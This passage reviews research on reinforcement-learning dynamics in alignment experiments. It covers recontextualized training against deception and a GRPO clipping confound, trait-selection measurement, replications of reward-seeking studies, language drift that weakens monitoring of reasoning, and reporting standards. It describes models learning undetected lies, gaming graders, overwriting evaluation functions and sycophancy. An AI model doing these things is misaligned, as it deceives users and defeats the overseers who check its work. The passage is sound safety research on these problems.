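In the experiments on evaluation criteria, special-cased code and sycophancy, the model learned by supervised fine-tuning on selected answers. Supervised fine-tuning has no importance ratios or negative advantages, and it has a definite stopping point, where the model's probabilities under the new prompt match the distribution of the selected answers. These results are good evidence that the wording of the two prompts matters, but much weaker evidence about how the method behaves with policy gradients over thousands of updates.

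### A clipping effect that looked like honesty

The researchers also tested the method on deception, using GRPO. An abstract on the website of MATS, the research fellowship where they did the work, lists lying to users as one of the four misbehaviors. The ICML abstract lists overwriting evaluation functions instead.

The experiment used a lie detector that caught 70 percent of lies. Truthful answers scored 1, detected lies −1 and undetected lies 2. A lie chosen at random would score −0.1 on average, but a model that learned which lies the detector missed could score higher than an honest one. The researchers trained a reward model on these preferences, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against it for about 300 steps, with three seeds.

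Training with any of three prompt pairs (honest then neutral, honest then lying, neutral then lying) produced higher true reward, which is zero for any deceptive answer, than ordinary training with any single prompt or with a stronger KL penalty. Using the lying prompt for both sampling and training did not help. One of the researchers later suggested that the prompt makes lies more common in the samples, and that this offsets the inoculation.

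The researchers later found a different cause for much of the benefit. They had computed GRPO's ratio with the training prompt in the numerator and the sampling prompt in the denominator. The ratio therefore often fell outside the clipping limits, and many answers contributed nothing to the update. Ordinary training produced comparable results when they gave its ratios the same skewed distribution, and so did training with random replacement prompts.

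The earlier example suggests how clipping can do this. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a bad answer with a ratio of 6 gets no gradient if its advantage is positive, and six times the usual weight if the advantage is negative. A good answer with a ratio of 0.44 gets no gradient if its advantage is negative. In this example, clipping removes exactly the updates that come from errors in the reward. Random prompts would not separate good answers from bad ones as cleanly, so their success suggests a more general effect, that fewer and smaller updates keep the model closer to its honest starting point.

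The researchers now recommend using the training prompt in both halves of the ratio. The ratio then starts at 1, and clipping depends only on what the model has learned, as in the separation of factors above. The finding does not undermine the experiment on evaluation criteria, which had no ratio to clip and in which irrelevant prompts failed. But it means the first deception result does not establish that the instruction to lie taught the model to resist lying.

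### Costs to instruction following and control

Recontextualization can train the model on answers that don't follow the instructions they are paired with. At the start of the deception experiment, only about a quarter of the model's answers were deceptive, but training paired every answer, including the honest ones, with an instruction to lie. The model could plausibly learn from this to pay less attention to instructions in general.

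The measured losses are small. In the sycophancy experiment, recontextualized models scored about 2 percent lower than ordinarily trained ones on IFEval, a test of precise instructions such as length limits, though their general answers improved. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-4.1-mini on the evaluation-criteria data raised its IFEval score, while recontextualized fine-tuning raised it less or slightly lowered it. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, showed no consistent loss. It also became harder to get the models to misbehave on request, which may be a problem for developers who look for loopholes in a training environment by telling a model to exploit them.

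The method can also cost something when the reward was fine all along. The researchers repeated the deception experiment with a detector that caught 95 percent of lies. The table gives standard errors in brackets:

| Training | Deceptive answers | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 0.92 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 4.4% (0.7) | 1.90 (0.08) |
| Recontextualized, neutral then lying | 6.0% (0.8) | 1.71 (0.06) |

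Ordinary training did better on both measures, but the differences are only about 1.5 and 2 standard errors, so they may be partly due to chance.

In the public discussion of the method, one reader argued from this result that recontextualization keeps training from reinforcing a bad trait, but that training on artificial data has its own drawbacks. The net benefit depends on how likely the model was to learn the trait otherwise, and a developer who is unsure of that may accept the drawbacks for no benefit. The same reader proposed using a lightweight classifier to pick out risky prompts and leaving the rest on-policy. Others suggested changing the prompt only for answers that a monitor flags. Either change would make the data less off-policy, but a classifier or monitor tends to miss the subtle answers that most need recontextualization.

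The first concern the researchers listed was that off-policy data might lower performance with algorithms designed for on-policy data. The second was that, over long training, the model might come to behave the same way under both prompts, which would remove the contrast that the protection depends on. They had seen no evidence of this, but a run of 300 steps leaves little time for it to develop.

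Long runs could also become unstable. If the model has stopped giving a bad answer under x_t but still gives it under x_g, training keeps pushing down the answer's probability under x_t, as it does with stored samples. This push fades only to the extent that learning under x_t carries over to x_g. No experiment has yet tested whether the continued push leads to collapse.

### How the training system can change a trait

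An alignment experiment usually compares how often a trait, such as deception, appears after two kinds of training. Its conclusion depends on what made the trait more or less common, which researchers now judge mostly by qualitative argument. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that change how common a trait is. Apollo, a lab that tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, developed the framework with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research and tested it on several training pipelines. It is meant to identify which pressure makes a misaligned trait more common, so that developers can address that pressure directly.

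*Steepest Paths First* (2026) applies a related idea to response length. It adapts an equation from quantitative genetics that predicts how selection on one trait changes the average of another. The prediction, computed on the model before any reinforcement learning, gave the correct direction of the early change in length in all three settings tested.

The first-order mathematics behind such predictions shows where off-policy error enters. Let z be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 otherwise, g_z the gradient of its frequency, and g_R the gradient of the average reward. If the training system's expected update is g_R + b, where b is its bias, then one small step of size η changes the frequency by about

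$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[z]\approx\eta\,\langle g_z,g_R\rangle+\eta\,\langle g_z,b\rangle.$$

The first term is the pressure from the reward, which the researcher wants to measure. The second is a bias from the training system. Suppose the reward raises deception by 0.02 percentage points per update and the bias lowers it by 0.015. After 500 updates, deception has risen by 2.5 points instead of 10, and the researcher may conclude that the reward is nearly harmless.

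The deception experiment demonstrated this problem. The treatment was further off-policy than the control, and the extra clipping changed the trait the researchers were measuring. We can still only infer whether numerical mismatch can do the same. Mismatched engines moved some token probabilities in the wrong direction in the VeXact tests, but those tests did not measure traits such as honesty. Such an error might affect both arms of an experiment equally, but it becomes a confound if one arm has longer responses, rarer tokens or more lag.

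### Weakly trained models that look safe

A model that learns little from a flawed reward also learns little of the misbehavior the reward encourages. The deception experiment shows this too, since a KL penalty strong enough to prevent deception also held back the training reward. The recontextualized runs reached a higher reward, so they were not simply undertrained, even though many of their answers no longer contributed to the updates.

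Comparing final checkpoints therefore isn't enough. If a treated model ends with 5 percent deception and a reward of 1.2, and a control ends with 15 percent and 1.8, the treatment may have just slowed learning overall. The fair comparison is with the control when its reward was 1.2. If the control's deception was already 12 percent at that point, the treatment has reduced deception beyond the effect of slower learning. If it was 5 percent, stopping the control early would have worked as well.

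Silent degradation can produce the same false reassurance. If a researcher expects training to create a reward hacker and it doesn't, the model may be robust, or a broken update may have taught it neither the task nor the hack. A negative result needs evidence that the model could learn in that setup, such as a control run in which a known behavior does spread.

### Findings that do not carry over

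*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether models try to please whatever grades them. The study fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of reinforcement learning on synthetic documents about what the grader likes and what another authority, such as the user, likes, then measured whose preferences each model followed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

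In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce another OpenAI result, in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved many alignment benchmarks. OpenAI had not released its environments or data, so Samyani and Jozdien built their own. In 100 steps of GRPO with 512 responses each, they reproduced the core results on GPT-OSS-20B, but the effects were much weaker on two other models. They suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough for those models and that newer models have less room to improve.

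These replications show that alignment findings can fail to carry over to another model and training setup. They do not show that off-policy updates are the reason, because the models, data and software all changed together. A difference in lag or engine mismatch is another possible cause, but researchers can check this only if both the original study and the replication recorded lag and mismatch.

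Training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different models. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B with 60 seeds on the same 2,400 prompts in the same order, and let the model choose its own reward from 0 to 9. Some runs produced a model that claimed to have feelings, others a self-declared party loyalist, and others a model that wrote hyphenated word salad. This is a toy experiment, and a model that rates itself is far less constrained than one with a fixed scorer. Still, anyone who ran only one seed could have reported its persona as the effect of the training.

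### Language drift without a fault in the software

Strange text in a training run can be a sign of collapse, but it also has a more ordinary cause. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study *language drift*, in which a model's written reasoning moves away from normal human language. This matters for safety because people and monitoring models read the reasoning to learn what a model intends. They measure drift as the average KL divergence

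$$\text{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big],$$

where P_human is an idealized distribution of human reasoning and answers.

Drift provably has no upper limit when the reward depends only on the final answer. The reasoning text can change in any way that leaves the chance of a correct answer the same, without affecting the reward. Supervised fine-tuning limits drift because the model must keep some probability on every text in the target distribution D. If the starting loss on a prompt is C and never rises, the probability of any text y stays above e^{−C/D(y)}. This floor is of little practical use for rare texts. With C = 1 and D(y) = 10^{−6}, it is e^{−1,000,000}.

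Under a further theorem, any cap on drift also limits the achievable reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers must accept more drift to keep improving their models. The theorem supports this less than it seems to, because drift as they define it can come entirely from the answers. Suppose human reasoning leads to the right answer 90 percent of the time. A model that writes exactly the same reasoning but answers correctly 99.9 percent of the time has a drift of 0.37, and at 99.9999 percent the drift is 1.06. Its reasoning is still as easy to follow as the human reasoning. Sullivan and Koller argue that such a model has changed what its reasoning means, since the same words now lead to different answers, but this is a different problem from illegible text.

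Their experiments measure legibility directly. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, with supervised fine-tuning and with DAPO, using five seeds for each combination. Three other small models then read the first part of each piece of reasoning, without the question, and guessed which answer the trained model would give. Since better performance might itself affect legibility, Sullivan and Koller also compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. In the table, a negative number means that readers found the reasoning from reinforcement learning harder to follow than that from supervised fine-tuning:

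| Base model | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | Legibility difference, best checkpoints | Legibility difference, similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Qwen is the exception. Sullivan and Koller's explanation is that drift is a side effect of discovering new behavior. Before training, Qwen already reached the right answer about 61 percent of the time but often carried on and invented another question, so much of what it had to learn was when to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems. The explanation fits the results, but only Qwen represents the easy case, and it differs from the other two models in many ways.

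Gemma learned less than Llama and also drifted less, so the less effective run again had less of the unwanted trait. Sullivan and Koller attribute Gemma's smaller drift to sparse rewards, which produce little change in the weights.

The theorems involve no inference engine, lag or rounding, so they show that optimization alone allows drift. The experiments cannot fully rule out a contribution from the training system, because supervised fine-tuning generates no responses and so has no engine mismatch to compare. A researcher who finds odd reasoning after a run cannot determine the cause from the text alone. Drift is more likely if the reasoning still helps other models predict the answer, while rising entropy and falling reward suggest collapse.

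Drift also differed between seeds. When models from the same base were given one another's reasoning, the Llama and Gemma models trained with reinforcement learning interpreted it less well than the supervised models did. A monitor that works on reasoning from one run may therefore do worse on another run with the same data and settings.

### What an alignment paper should report

Readers of an alignment paper need enough information to tell an effect of the treatment from an effect of the updates. Most of the following measurements come from quantities that the training software already computes. A paper should give them separately for the treatment and the control:

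| Quantity | What to report | Confound it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Policy lag | Average and maximum lag in updates, and updates per batch | One arm learns from older responses |
| Engine mismatch | Difference in log-probability under the same weights and the same prompt, over the course of training | One arm has noisier or more biased updates |
| Importance weights | Share of tokens clipped or responses dropped, split by the sign of the advantage, and effective sample size | Clipping removes some kinds of answers in one arm only |
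| Seeds | Result of every seed, including failed runs | A single run passes for the effect of the method |
| Learning | Trait frequency plotted against reward on fresh responses from the deployed policy | A weakly trained model passes for a safe one |

For recontextualization, the importance weights also need to be split by cause, into factors for the prompt change, lag and mismatch. In the example with misbehavior rates of 10 and 60 percent, the prompt change alone reduces the effective sample size to about 26 percent of the batch. That reduction would be alarming in an ordinary run, but here the trainer never applies the weights for the prompt change. Only the lag and mismatch factors indicate whether something is wrong with the update, and a single combined number would hide them.

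The on-policy control needs the same reward, number of updates and random seeds as the treatment, with fresh responses, matching engines and one prompt for both sampling and training. Since either prompt could affect the result alone, the cleanest design runs a control with each. A further control should keep the data off-policy but swap in an irrelevant prompt that shifts the importance weights by a similar amount. Random prompts exposed the clipping effect in the deception experiment, and at about 300 updates per run, the extra compute is small compared with the risk of publishing the wrong explanation.
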